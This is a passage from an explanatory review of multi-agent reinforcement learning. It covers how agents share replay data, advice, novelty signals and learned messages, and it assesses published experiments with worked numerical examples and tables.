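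The common policy also learned from everyone's data, yet it delivered fewer shelves than independent robots in both warehouses, so extra data cannot fully explain SEAC's success. Robots with identical policies find it harder to take different roles, and Berenji and Vengerov's agents had the same difficulty when they shared one policy. SEAC agents start from different random weights and can stay different. Most of their importance weights lay between 0.5 and 1.5, which suggests that their policies were similar but not identical. Christianos and colleagues also suggest that sharing keeps agents learning at the same pace. Among independent robots, the first to learn may make all the deliveries and leave the others nothing to learn from.

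### When most of the data comes from others

In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019) had agents with different learning settings play in separate copies of a game and learn from one common buffer. To prevent erratic updates, their actor-critic method clips each weight, typically at 1, which introduces an error when weights are well above 1. Suppose agent A goes right 90% of the time and agent B goes left 90% of the time, and going right is worth 10 and going left nothing. The state is worth 9 to A. In ten moves by B, the nine to the left have a weight of 1/9 each and together count as one move. The single move to the right should have a weight of 9, but after clipping it also counts as one. A therefore values the state at 5 instead of 9, however much data B adds to the buffer.

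Agents that shared their buffer in this way did worse than agents with no replay at all. Schmitt and colleagues fixed this with a filter. For each stored state, the receiver calculates which policy the clipped weights would actually evaluate, and skips the record if that policy is too far from its own. Each agent also included some of its own fresh data in every batch, and one transition in eight was enough. With both measures, nine agents that shared a buffer reached a median of 370% of human performance on 57 Atari games after 50 million steps each, compared with 233% for agents with separate buffers. Both figures are for the best of the nine agents, so the effect of sharing on the other eight is less clear.

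Q-learners don't need importance weights, but they have a related problem. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ten learners on a shared buffer, with one of them acting in each episode. In most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks, the individual learners performed worse than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data.

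To find out why agents can perform worse when they share experience, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on identical batches. One had chosen the moves in 90% of the episodes and the other in 10%, and the second did much worse. The likely reason is that an agent which overrates an action will soon try it and correct the error, but if others choose nearly all the moves, the action may go untried and the error can persist. A larger buffer helped only in some tasks. Smaller groups reduced the drop in performance, as did a method that trained each member to predict the others' values as a side task.

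This experiment suggests that a neural network learns less from another agent's transition than from one of its own, although the proofs of linear speedup give the two equal weight. It does not show that ten agents should avoid sharing data, because its ten members divided one agent's experience among them, whereas ten agents that all act at once produce ten times as much.

When agents share a world, transitions also become outdated as the other agents learn. If A records that a corridor is clear while B is using another route, the record becomes misleading once B starts using the corridor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remedy by Foerster and colleagues, who store a "fingerprint" with each transition, such as the training iteration or the sender's exploration rate, so that the learner can roughly identify which policies produced it.

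### Sending only the surprising transitions

If too much borrowed data does harm, agents could send less of it. Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each Q-learning agent send only the transitions that surprised it most. The measure of surprise is the *temporal-difference error*

| r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |,

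the size of the correction that Q-learning would make before the learning rate scales it down. If an agent values a move at −8, earns −1 and lands in a cell from which it expects −4, the error with γ = 1 is 3.

Each agent keeps the errors of its last 1,500 transitions. With a target bandwidth of 0.1, it sends a new transition if its error ranks among the largest 10% of these, and every other agent adds it to its own buffer. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried a threshold calculated from the mean and variance of the errors, which performed similarly. They also tried choosing transitions at random, weighted by error, which performed no better and sometimes worse, possibly because a skipped transition is never reconsidered.

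In their main test, Pursuit, eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving evaders on a 16 by 16 grid, and at least two pursuers must surround an evader to catch it. In Battle, two teams of six fight each other, and in Adversarial Pursuit, eight prey avoid four predators. In the last two, only one team shared experience, and its opponents had already finished training. The table gives the sharing team's total reward late in training.

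| | Pursuit | Battle | Adversarial Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 181 | 9.5 | −720 |
| Selective sharing, bandwidth 0.1 | 455 | 17.1 | −506 |
| One common policy | −139 | 15.2 | −269 |

Selective sharing beat no sharing in all three games and in several others. The common policy failed in Pursuit, where agents must approach an evader from different sides, but worked best for the fleeing prey, which can all behave alike.

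Gerstgrasser and colleagues varied the bandwidth, the fraction of transitions each agent sends, from 0.0001 to 1 in Pursuit. Agents that sent everything ended slightly below agents that sent nothing. Performance peaked when agents sent between 1% and 10% of their transitions, and even much lower bandwidths helped early in training. The work of Lin and colleagues suggests that the share of an agent's own transitions in its buffer may explain this. If all eight pursuers send everything, only one transition in eight in an agent's buffer is its own. At a bandwidth of 0.1, an agent receives 0.7 transitions for each one it collects, so 59% are its own, and at 0.01 the figure is 93%. Borrowed transitions probably make up a larger share of training than of the buffer, because agents replay surprising transitions more often.

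However, a small random selection of transitions gave no significant gain, so the choice of what to send mattered as well as the amount.

The sender's surprise is only a rough guide to what the receiver needs, because an obstacle that surprises A may already be familiar to B. Gerstgrasser and colleagues expect the rule to work only among agents in similar roles, and all their experiments use such agents.

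*Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (Dahal and Vaezi, 2025) simulated two neighbouring mobile-phone base stations that learned to set the power and direction of their signals. A station sent a transition only when interference from the other cell exceeded a threshold, which happened about a quarter of the time. The pair achieved 98% of the data rate of stations that shared everything, and clearly more than stations that shared nothing. Unlike in Pursuit, sharing everything was slightly better than sharing selectively. This is compatible with the explanation above, because with two agents, half of each agent's data still comes from its own experience under full sharing.

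### What a win over a baseline establishes

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran SEAC in Pursuit. After 800,000 steps it performed far worse than Q-learners that shared nothing, and it needed about eight million steps to catch up. The independent agents that SEAC had beaten in its own tests were actor-critic agents. In Pursuit, the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than whether the agents shared experience.

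The informative comparison is therefore between two groups that use the same learner and differ only in sharing. Both studies made this comparison and found a gain from sharing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues chose settings that suited the non-sharing agents and kept them for the sharing ones, which makes their gain more convincing. QMIX and MADDPG scored zero in both warehouses in the table, so they did not learn there with the settings and steps they had. Those scores don't show how sharing compares with centralised training that works. MADDPG did learn in the predator task, where it matched SEAC.

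Small differences in method can also change a conclusion. Christianos and colleagues tested sharing among Q-learners that sampled equally from everyone's buffers, without selecting particular experiences. Sharing raised the average score in a foraging task but only made the results steadier in a warehouse task. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite this as a case where sharing did not improve Q-learning, which is true only of the warehouse task.

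Five training runs per method are enough to establish a large gain like the one in the bigger warehouse, but not to rank methods that score close together. The choice of tasks is a greater limitation, because the agents in these benchmarks describe the world in the same terms and have similar roles. The results therefore don't show how well the methods would work for agents with conflicting goals or different sensors, or for a group with a defective member.

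### Who shares with whom

Designers can limit whom agents send experience to, as well as how much they send. Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* with a method called SAPIENS. Ten Q-learners each played their own copy of the same task. At the end of an episode, an agent had a set probability of copying a random batch of transitions from its buffer to each of its neighbours in a network.

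The task was a crafting game in which an agent combines two elements to make a new one and earns more for more advanced elements. It came in three versions:

- In the single-path version, one chain of combinations leads to the best result.
- In the merging-paths version, chains A and B each lead to a decent result, but the best one requires making the first two elements of both chains and then combining them.
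- In the best-of-ten version, only one of ten chains leads to the best result.

The networks were fully connected, a ring, a small-world network (mostly local links plus a few long ones) and changing pairs. In the changing pairs, agents shared with their partner, and one occasionally visited another pair for ten episodes. A group succeeded if at least one member found the best result.

| Who shares | Single path | Merging paths | Best of ten |
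|---|---|---|---|
| Changing pairs | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Small-world network | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ring | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Everyone with everyone | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

For the changing pairs on merging paths, Nisioti and colleagues report 0.65 in their text and 0.75 in their table, but the spread in the table fits 0.65.

On the merging paths, the changing pairs did significantly better than the fully connected group and the ring, but not significantly better than the group that shared nothing. The pairs succeeded in 13 of 20 trials (0.65) and the group that shared nothing in 8 of 20 (0.4), a gap that chance would produce about one time in five. Nisioti and colleagues also tuned the pairs' visiting pattern on this same task. The results therefore firmly show that full connection did harm, a clear case of negative transfer. Only the best-of-ten version shows that sharing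 over the right network beat not sharing.

The isolated group scored surprisingly low. A lone agent succeeded in 30% of trials on the merging paths, so at least one of ten isolated agents should succeed in about 97% of trials, but the group succeeded in only 40%. Every method trained for the same total time, so the ten agents may have split the number of training steps that the lone agent had to itself.

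On the single path, Nisioti and colleagues conclude that sharing brought no benefit, because isolated groups found the best result as quickly as the others, after about 236,000 steps. But their table also shows that the last member found it after 300,000 to 360,000 steps in the sharing groups and 830,000 in the isolated group. The 830,000 figure has a spread of zero and may come from a single trial, but the difference suggests that sharing helped the slower members without speeding up the first discovery.

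### How sharing reduces diversity

Nisioti and colleagues counted the different transitions in each agent's buffer and in all of a group's buffers combined. On the single-path task, fully connected groups had the most varied individual buffers but the least variety across the group as a whole. Suppose ten agents each have a buffer of 1,000 transitions. If they are isolated, they can store up to 10,000 different transitions between them. If every agent copies everything to all the others, the ten buffers end up holding the same 1,000, though each may be more varied than an isolated agent's.

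The loss then compounds, because networks that train on the same records come to value the same actions, so the agents act alike and collect similar new records. On the merging paths, suppose one agent finds the rewards of chain A early. In a fully connected group, all nine others soon train on its transitions and follow chain A to its end before any of them has tried to combine the two chains. With changing pairs, the other four pairs are unaffected at first. One of those pairs may still be exploring chain B when a visitor arrives with knowledge of chain A, which gives them what they need for the best result.

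A varied memory alone does not produce success, however. In the best-of-ten version, the isolated group had the least varied memory, presumably because its members kept repeating the few chains they had found. The small-world group had the most varied memory but succeeded in only a tenth of the trials. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that a group also needs time to follow a promising chain locally before news of other chains arrives.

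The amount of experience shared matters as well as the network. In a separate grid game, a short route leads to a reward of 2 and a harder one to 5. Twenty fully connected agents converged on the worse route, although some had found the better one early on. They did well when they shared after every episode in batches of at most six transitions, but often failed with batches of 36. On the merging paths, fully connected agents still did poorly in larger groups, whereas agents in sparser networks improved as the group grew.

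The SAPIENS groups did worse when they shared surprising transitions more often, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the opposite. Nisioti and colleagues attribute their result to a mismatch between the sender's priorities and the receiver's, and suggest that receivers recalculate the error themselves. A 2026 study of drone teams, *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams*, points to another way priorities reduce diversity. When several learners draw from one prioritised buffer, they keep drawing the same few surprising transitions, so the number of distinct transitions drawn grows much more slowly than the number of draws.

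More recent work on networks gives mixed results, and none repeats the SAPIENS comparison with replay data. In *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, ten agents did about as well on a ring as when fully connected, but they coordinated their critics rather than exchanging transitions. In the simulated teams of *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026), the best link density depended on how well the members could search. Dense networks did best when agents had accurate information about which direction to improve in, and slightly sparser ones did better when agents often faced many local optima. Language-model agents in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) gained most in fully connected and hierarchical groups, even though their diversity fell.

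## Deep-learning experiments that share advice and novelty signals

Agents that share experience send whole transitions, often thousands of them. They can send much less by sharing advice or novelty signals instead. In *action advising*, one agent tells another which action it would take in the other's situation. In *novelty sharing*, each agent sends one number that measures how new its latest observation is to that agent. Because these messages are so short, the receiver has little information with which to check them.

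### Advice between agents that are all learning

Early work on advising paired a trained expert, the teacher, with a beginner, the student. According to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this setup requires only a common set of actions and a way to communicate. Agents that advise each other need to share more of the ontology, because the student sends its observation and the teacher must interpret it as if it were the teacher's own.

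In 2017, da Silva, Glatt and Costa, in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents that were all learning from scratch advise each other. A learner can still be useful if it has already explored the region another has just entered. Each agent judges its own confidence from its number of visits, n, to a state. A student broadcasts a request with probability

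(1 + 0.5)^(−√n),

and an agent that hears it answers with probability

1 − (1 + 1.5)^(−g√n),

where n now counts the teacher's visits and g is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values in that state. A large gap means that the choice of action matters. The table assumes a gap of 0.4.

| Own visits to the state | Chance of asking | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 31% |
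| 4 | 44% | 52% |
| 25 | 13% | 84% |
| 100 | 2% | 97% |

If several teachers answer, the student follows the majority, and if none does, it acts as usual. The rule doesn't compare the student with a teacher, so when both have visited a state four times, the student still gets advice from that teacher about 23% of the time, although neither knows much.

Each agent also has an *advice budget* that separately limits how many times it may receive and give advice, here 1,000 each. Unanswered requests don't count against the budget, so it understates how many messages agents send. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a single budget for asking and giving because both drain the same battery.

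Da Silva and colleagues tested the method in simulated robot football, with three learners attacking a skilled goalkeeper. Over 50 runs, the advised agents scored significantly more often than unadvised ones from about episode 1,400 to the end, at episode 5,000. They used less than 40% of their budget. Two older methods did worse with the same budget:

- Agents that shared successful episodes, as Tan's hunters did, used up the budget within 80 episodes and gained only a brief speed-up.
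- Agents with permanently assigned teachers, who gave advice whenever the gap between their Q-values was large, learned significantly more slowly than unadvised agents between about episodes 100 and 750. The gap means little while the Q-values themselves are still mostly noise.

Permanently assigned teachers slowed learning at first (negative transfer), even when one of the three agents had trained beforehand, because the two beginners were also teaching.

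Visit counts work in small or coarsely divided worlds, but a neural network may never receive the same observation twice. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) describes how the first multi-agent deep-learning version replaced visit counts with *random network distillation*, in which one network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The prediction error is small for familiar kinds of observation and large for new ones.

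It matters when students ask for advice, as well as how often. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), students that spent their advice budget as early as possible were the most vulnerable when the budget was large.

### Advice on what to avoid

Six miners on a 12 by 12 grid can collect stones, for a reward of 0.3 each, or mine gold. A piece of gold gives a reward of 30 but takes ten steps to mine, each with a penalty of 1. Ten steps of mining therefore earn 20, compared with 3 for collecting stones, but an agent that gives up mining after nine steps has lost 9. Agents discover the stones first, and those that follow their teachers' advice spread the habit of collecting them through the team.

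Ba, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed the CONS method for such tasks. A teacher answers only if it has seen the student's observation more often than the student, or expects more reward from it. The teacher then sends its best and worst actions, with the probability it gives each. The student moves its own probabilities part of the way towards these, giving more weight to teachers that know the observation well and have clear preferences. Warnings about the worst action carry more weight at first, and recommendations of the best action carry more later. With the miners' settings, warnings have all the weight when sharing starts at episode 5,000, half at 10,000 and a quarter at 20,000.

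The student can still choose a different action. Under the published formulas, a student with five actions directly selects its top-rated action at most about 26% of the time, however certain its teachers are. Otherwise it discards the worst and picks at random from the rest.

CONS matched independent learners and da Silva and colleagues' method in half as many episodes, then surpassed both. Its agents used 30% of the advice budget that the older method used, and 34% in a harder version with three miners. Q-learners that pooled their experience hardly benefited, because their records contained very little successful mining.

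Removing the warnings from CONS hurt performance more than removing the recommendations. This is surprising because the first steps of mining bring only penalties, so one might expect early warnings to steer other agents away from the gold. Ba and colleagues say warnings help by narrowing the search.

In another task, agents had to divide the work of cleaning a river and picking apples. Independent Q-learners and agents using da Silva and colleagues' method both temporarily did worse midway through training because they kept switching roles. The drop was larger for the latter, which had to follow advice. This is the diversity problem again, since an apple picker that follows a good cleaner's advice becomes a second cleaner. CONS ended with the best results and used 8% of the older method's advice budget. The comparisons use three to five training runs per task. Ba and colleagues add that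 strictly following advice would be better when the best strategy is obvious.

### Consensus-based advice, step by step

The most recent of these methods, *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, June 2026), tries to measure whether teacher and student are in similar situations. It first trains a network that turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers, the agent's *consensus*. The training pushes the agents' lists to agree, so that each list describes the overall situation and not just one agent's view of it. Agents add this list to the input of their Q-networks. Training the consensus network requires several agents' views of the same situation, which suggests that the method needs communication beyond the advice or a common trainer.

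Advice then works as follows:

1. The student broadcasts its observation, its consensus, its highest and lowest Q-values, and the *entropy* of its Q-values. Entropy is zero when one action is clearly best and high when all look alike.
2. A teacher answers only if it meets two conditions. It must have seen the observation before and be at least as certain as the student, meaning that its entropy is no higher. Its own value estimate must also lie between the student's lowest and highest Q-values.
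3. The teacher sends its probability for every action, together with its consensus.
4. The student weights the teachers by similarity and certainty, and uses the weights to score each action.
5. The student draws an action from its own policy. If that action is among the K lowest-scored ones, it draws again.
6. The student adds a fraction of the chosen action's score to its reward and learns from the total.

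Each teacher's weight is proportional to e^(−D × H), where D is the distance between its consensus and the student's and H is its entropy. For example, if two teachers have an entropy of 1 and distances of 0.2 and 0.8, then e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and e^(−0.8) ≈ 0.45, which normalise to weights of about 0.65 and 0.35.

Suppose the nearer teacher gives "left" a probability of 0.7, the farther one gives "up" 0.7, and both give every other action 0.1. The weighted averages are 0.49 for left, 0.31 for up, and 0.10 each for right and down. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 gives scores of 0.24, 0.06, −0.15 and −0.15. With K = 2, a student that draws "right" or "down" draws again. If its own policy picks one of these half the time, the second draw lowers the chance of taking one to a quarter. A student whose policy always picks "right" will still go right.

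Zu and colleagues added CCKS to independent Q-learners in StarCraft battles and simulated football. They compared it with plain independent Q-learning, CONS, da Silva and colleagues' method, and I2Q, in which each agent learns an idealised model of how the world responds to it. Over five training runs per task, CCKS learned faster and won more StarCraft battles, with the largest lead early in training. In football it scored more and finished episodes sooner. Zu and colleagues show these results as curves, without a table of final scores.

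The comparison with CONS has limited value because CONS counts exact observations, and StarCraft observations contain distances and health values that rarely repeat exactly. Ba and colleagues consider CONS suitable only for discrete tasks. The first answering condition of CCKS also relies on a count of exact observations.

On one StarCraft map, removing any component lowered the win rate. Agents without the consensus, or without shared knowledge, did only slightly worse than the full method, while agents without the scores performed more erratically and sometimes declined. This ranking is odd because the scores are calculated from the shared knowledge, and it suggests that advice contributed only part of the gain on that map. In football, a small K made learning slow, while a very large K made it fast at first but led to worse final performance.

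CCKS has no advice budget. If ten agents each ask all the others for advice, they send 90 requests and receive up to 90 replies in a single step, and the size of each reply grows with the number of actions.

### Do the filters cure over-reliance?

All these designs are meant to stop a student from following a teacher whose knowledge does not fit the student's situation. Da Silva and colleagues cite work that concluded as early as 1996 that too much advice can hamper a learner. Each design filters out some bad advice, but not all of it.

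The weights in CCKS are relative, so if only one teacher answers, it gets a weight of 1 however different its situation is from the student's. Certainty can also outweigh distance, so the filter can favour confident advice from a very different situation, which it should catch. For example, a teacher with zero entropy at a distance of 5 gets a weight of 0.55, while a teacher with an entropy of 1 at a distance of 0.2 gets 0.45. The distance compares the agents' current observations rather than what they have learned, so a teacher that knows the student's surroundings well may lose weight because it is elsewhere at the time.

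The second answering condition can block the most useful advice. If a student has only collected stones, its highest Q-value near a gold mine might be 3, while an agent that has learned to mine has a Q-value of 20 there. That agent cannot advise the student because its estimate is outside the student's range. Under CONS, the agent qualifies as a teacher because its estimate is higher, but so does an agent that overrates the situation.

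A filter based on the agents' own confidence cannot detect a mistake they all share. For example, five miners that have collected stones hundreds of times can all be familiar with the task and certain, but wrong. The best performers are not always the best teachers either, according to earlier research cited in *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, measured how much bad advice an obedient student can tolerate. Their teachers were trained in advance, each for one of five goals on a 10 by 10 grid, and the goal moved every ten episodes. Learning failed when teachers were available, or gave correct advice, less than 60% of the time. Wrong advice was always the teacher's worst action, which helps explain the threshold. If good advice moves the student one cell closer to the goal and bad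 advice moves it one cell away, ten steps bring it two cells closer at 60% accuracy and take it two cells farther away at 40%. Random errors would do less harm. Mesto and Cruz tested accuracy in steps of 20 points, so the real threshold could be anywhere between 40% and 60%.

CONS and CCKS both outperform strict obedience in experiments, which shows that filtering reduces the harm. The experiments do not test whether filtering eliminates it, because the agents have the same observations, the same actions and compatible goals, and no test includes a confident teacher from a different situation. The goal-aware advisors of Du and colleagues avoid one kind of mismatch by planning a path to the receiver's own goal, but they need a map and a declared goal.

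Having the student stop asking for advice protects it more dependably. Under da Silva and colleagues' rule, a student asks only 2% of the time after 100 visits, so it can correct what it was told. CCKS does not reduce advice in this way, and its advice also changes the reward. If the added score favours a worse action by more than the real difference in value, the student will learn to prefer that action for as long as its teachers recommend it. Castagna's method sends the student selected experience instead of overriding its choices. It matched or beat the other transfer methods in four environments, but it again requires larger messages.

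### One number for how new an observation is

A novelty signal changes what the receiver finds rewarding but cannot specify which actions to take. The change matters most when the environment itself rarely gives a reward.

*Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024) gives the example of two agents on a 30 by 30 grid, where a closed door leads to a target room. The door opens only while one agent stands on a switch. The other can then enter the room, where a second switch lets its partner in. Each agent receives 100 points when both are inside, and nothing before that.

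An agent that explores alone can give itself an intrinsic reward of 10/√n for its nth visit to a cell. Suppose A stands on the switch, which it has visited 400 times, while B walks through the door into a cell it has never seen. A's novelty reward is 0.5 and B's is 10. If A counts only its own reward, it has little reason to stay, although the pair has just reached something new.

In MACE, the method of Jiang and colleagues, each agent sends its novelty value to all the others at every training step, and every agent uses the sum of these values as its intrinsic reward. With this reward, agent A receives 10.5 for standing on the switch. The agents send nothing after training.

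The sum does not tell A whether it caused B's discovery, so MACE adds a second reward:

z × log [ p(a | o, z) / π(a | o) ].

Here z is the discounted novelty that B went on to collect, π(a | o) is how often A takes action a after observing o, and p(a | o, z) is how often A had taken that action when B went on to collect z. Suppose A moves towards the switch 25% of the time in general, but 75% of the time when B's later novelty was 50. The reward is then 50 × log 3, or about 55, which the grid-world setting scales down to 0.55. If A's move made no difference, the two frequencies are equal and the reward is zero. A can only calculate the reward at the end of the episode, but needs no further messages to do so.

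Jiang and colleagues ran five to eight training runs per task. Agents rewarded only for their own novelty solved none of three grid tasks with doors and switches. Agents rewarded for their summed novelty did better, and the full method did best. The full method also did best in three cooking tasks in which two agents must pass items over a counter, and there the sum mattered more than the second reward. In a StarCraft battle between teams of three marines, where each marine can fire without help, agents rewarded only for their own novelty learned to win in three of eight runs. They learned nothing in another battle, where one marine must run while the other shoots. Rewarding only local novelty therefore works worst where one agent's progress depends on another's.

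MACE's second reward needs careful tuning. The best weight in the grid environment was 0.01, and weights ten times larger or smaller performed significantly worse. The weights chosen for the three StarCraft maps ranged from 0.005 to 1. MACE also requires every agent to be able to communicate with every other agent. CMAE, a centralised method with access to the full state, needed fewer samples than MACE on two of the grid tasks, so MACE trades some learning speed for low communication traffic.

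Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, also reward agents for what is new to their teammates, but with central training. In a small maze with a locked door, this raised the best average reward from 1.32 to 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. The result supports rewarding this kind of novelty, but the evidence is for centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) notes that many multi-agent novelty rewards depend on central signals.

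### What a novelty number leaves out

Summed novelty does not stop agents from searching the same places. Each MACE agent counts only its own visits, so if A explores a room and B follows, B reports every cell as new and both agents earn the reward a second time. In a pursuit game, Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues (2025, *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL*) instead stopped treating an observation as new for any agent once k agents had seen it. With k = 1, agents learned faster at first than agents with individual novelty, but later fell behind them. Larger values of k gave worse results. Over 15 runs, sharing replay data helped more than sharing novelty.

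*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) addresses duplication by rewarding each agent according to how much its observation, compared with a substitute, changes the likelihood of what the group has observed. Agents with this reward learned faster in tasks with sparse rewards. The calculation needs the group's joint observations, which take more bandwidth to send than one number.

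A sum of the agents' novelty signals also misses new combinations of familiar positions. If A has often stood on the switch and B at the door, but never at the same time, both report low novelty when the door first opens for B.

In a bounded environment with a shared ontology, agents could avoid both problems with little communication or memory. An observation in the two-agent grid task gives the agent's cell, one of 900, and whether the door is open. This fits into 11 bits, while a novelty value at the usual precision takes 32. Agents that sent their positions could count each other's visits and could also count pairs of positions in a table of 810,000 entries. Sending a novelty value instead of an observation reduces traffic only when observations are large, as in the cooking tasks, where each contains 38 values.

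## Experiments without a shared vocabulary at the start

Agents can send a position in a few bits only if they already share a numbering of the cells. Agents without an agreed vocabulary have to discover what signals mean by using them, or translate between terms that each agent learned alone. The time this takes and the ways it fails indicate how much a shared ontology helps.

### Two signals and no agreed meaning

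In the earlier meeting problem, only A could see which of the cells X and Y was free. Now suppose A can send only the signals 0 and 1, which have no agreed meaning. Two codes work perfectly. In one, 0 means "go to X" and 1 means "go to Y", and in the other the meanings are swapped. If A uses one code and B the other, B always walks to the blocked cell and the team earns nothing, less than the average of 5 it earns without a channel.

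The agents can also get stuck before they settle on any code. While B ignores the signals, A has no reason to prefer 0 or 1, and while A signals at random, B has no reason to pay attention.

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) proposed two ways for agents to learn a code. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), agents treat a message as a second action. Each agent uses its network to estimate Q-values for its moves and signals, picks one of each, and updates both sets of estimates from the team's reward. Independent agents can do this under DTDE, but they face the deadlock just described.

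Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) avoids the deadlock by giving the sender more feedback. During training, the message is a number between 0 and 1 that feeds directly into the receiver's network. Suppose B's network estimates the value of going to X as 4 + 2m, where m is the message, and A sends 0.5, so the estimate is 5. The trip earns 10 if X is free, so a higher m would have made the estimate more accurate, and nothing if X is blocked, so a lower m would have been better. The training program passes this correction, the *gradient*, back through the channel into A's network, and A learns to send high numbers when X is free and low ones when it is blocked. Under RIAL, A's only feedback would be the reward, which averages 5 for both signals. After training, the agents round each message to 0 or 1.

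Researchers usually train such channels centrally, mainly because gradients pass from one agent's network to another's. This is a form of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which the agents need only the channel itself when they act.

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on a riddle about prisoners. Each day one prisoner, chosen at random, enters a room with a light switch, sees its position and may flip it. The group wins if somebody correctly announces that everyone has visited the room. By their formula, each prisoner in a group of four has about 10^53,000 possible policies. With three prisoners, all the methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, independent RIAL agents did no better than agents that could not communicate, while DIAL agents that shared one network did best. In another task, each agent saw a picture of a digit and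 had to convey it to its partner one bit at a time. DIAL solved this task, but RIAL failed to learn it.

Sharing one network helped both methods on the riddle. Agents with the same network respond to a signal in similar ways from the start, so sharing a network partly replaces a shared vocabulary.

### Learning a code without central training

*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) avoids the deadlock in another way, by making the choice of message independent of reward. Each agent uses its own data to train an encoder, which turns its observation into a message, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct that observation from all the agents' messages. Its messages therefore come to identify what it sees whether or not anyone responds. The receiver can then learn to use a signal that always accompanies "left" as it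 would any other observation. The agents exchange messages but no gradients or weights, so training is fully decentralised.

In the simplest test, only one of two agents sees whether the state is "left" or "right", and each agent earns its own reward. Agents that learned to reconstruct their observations did better than agents that treated messages as actions, even when the sender gained nothing by informing the other agent. Replacing the messages with random or zeroed ones lowered performance, so the receivers were using the messages.

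The method has a weakness that does not show up in these small tasks. When an agent sees a great deal but can send only a few symbols, the reward gives it no information about which details matter to the receiver. Its messages may describe its surroundings well but be irrelevant to the receiver's goal.

### Whom to address, when to speak and how many bits to use

Later work mostly kept central training and refined the channel. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, list what a method must determine: what a message contains, when and to whom agents send it, how they combine incoming messages, and how they use the result. Designers can fix each of these by hand or let the agents learn it.

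CommNet, from 2016, averages the agents' internal vectors. IC3Net adds a gate that learns when an agent should send messages. TarMAC uses attention, a learned weighting, so that a message can affect some receivers more than others. CommFormer learns which pairs of agents should be linked.

None of these methods adjusts the precision of a message. *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the training objective for the approximate length of each message in bits. In the demonstration, a speaker on an 8 by 8 grid sees the goal and a listener has to reach it. The goal is one of six cells, some much more likely than others. The trained pair always succeeded. The speaker used an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, which came up 51.5% of the time, and 15.98 bits for the rarest, which came up 0.3% of the time.

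This pattern is efficient, but the messages are longer than necessary, with a reported average of 4.75 bits against a theoretical minimum of 1.81 for these frequencies. A designer who knew the six goals could number them and always send three bits. Giving more common goals shorter codes, of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 bits, would reduce the average to about 1.84. Kapoor and colleagues partly attribute the long messages for rare goals to a lack of practice, since the rarest goal appeared in only 52 training episodes. Agents with an agreed list of goals would not need that practice.

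The penalty per bit also needs careful tuning. With a very low penalty, the speaker used about 110 bits per episode. A higher penalty cut this to 90 without lowering the success rate, but one high enough to leave only a few bits reduced the success rate to 55%. Kapoor and colleagues added the technique to four existing methods and tested it on traffic, pursuit and football tasks. It cut communication by one to five orders of magnitude and usually kept or improved the success rate, though the uncertainty was large in the hardest tasks.

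*Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) compares methods under equal communication budgets. The budget, β, limits the product of the number of values in a message, the number of rounds per step, and the fraction of the group that each agent addresses. Many older methods use one internal vector both for choosing actions and for sending messages, so a smaller message also leaves the agent less capacity for its own decisions. The paper's own method, SLIM, separates these two uses. The table gives results for the largest budget, 64 values, over four training runs.

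| Method | Pursuit: steps to catch the prey | Traffic junction: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 24.8 | 77.0% |
| IC3Net | 20.1 | 80.6% |
| TarMAC | 17.9 | 71.0% |
| CommFormer | 14.1 | 96.0% |
| SLIM | 12.6 | 97.2% |

Canesse and colleagues then cut the communication budget in steps from 64 values to one. SLIM's performance fell little, with a minor drop on the traffic junction task, while CommFormer, CommNet and IC3Net deteriorated much more. The comparison somewhat favours SLIM because the researchers tuned its training settings for these tasks but used the published settings for most of the other methods. SLIM agents can also store past messages, which helped in the pursuit task because the prey never moves and old sightings stay accurate.

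Even the smallest budget is more than agents with a shared ontology would need to send a simple record. One value takes 32 bits, while the record "cell (4,2): obstacle" on a 10 by 10 grid takes nine.

### Channels that lose messages

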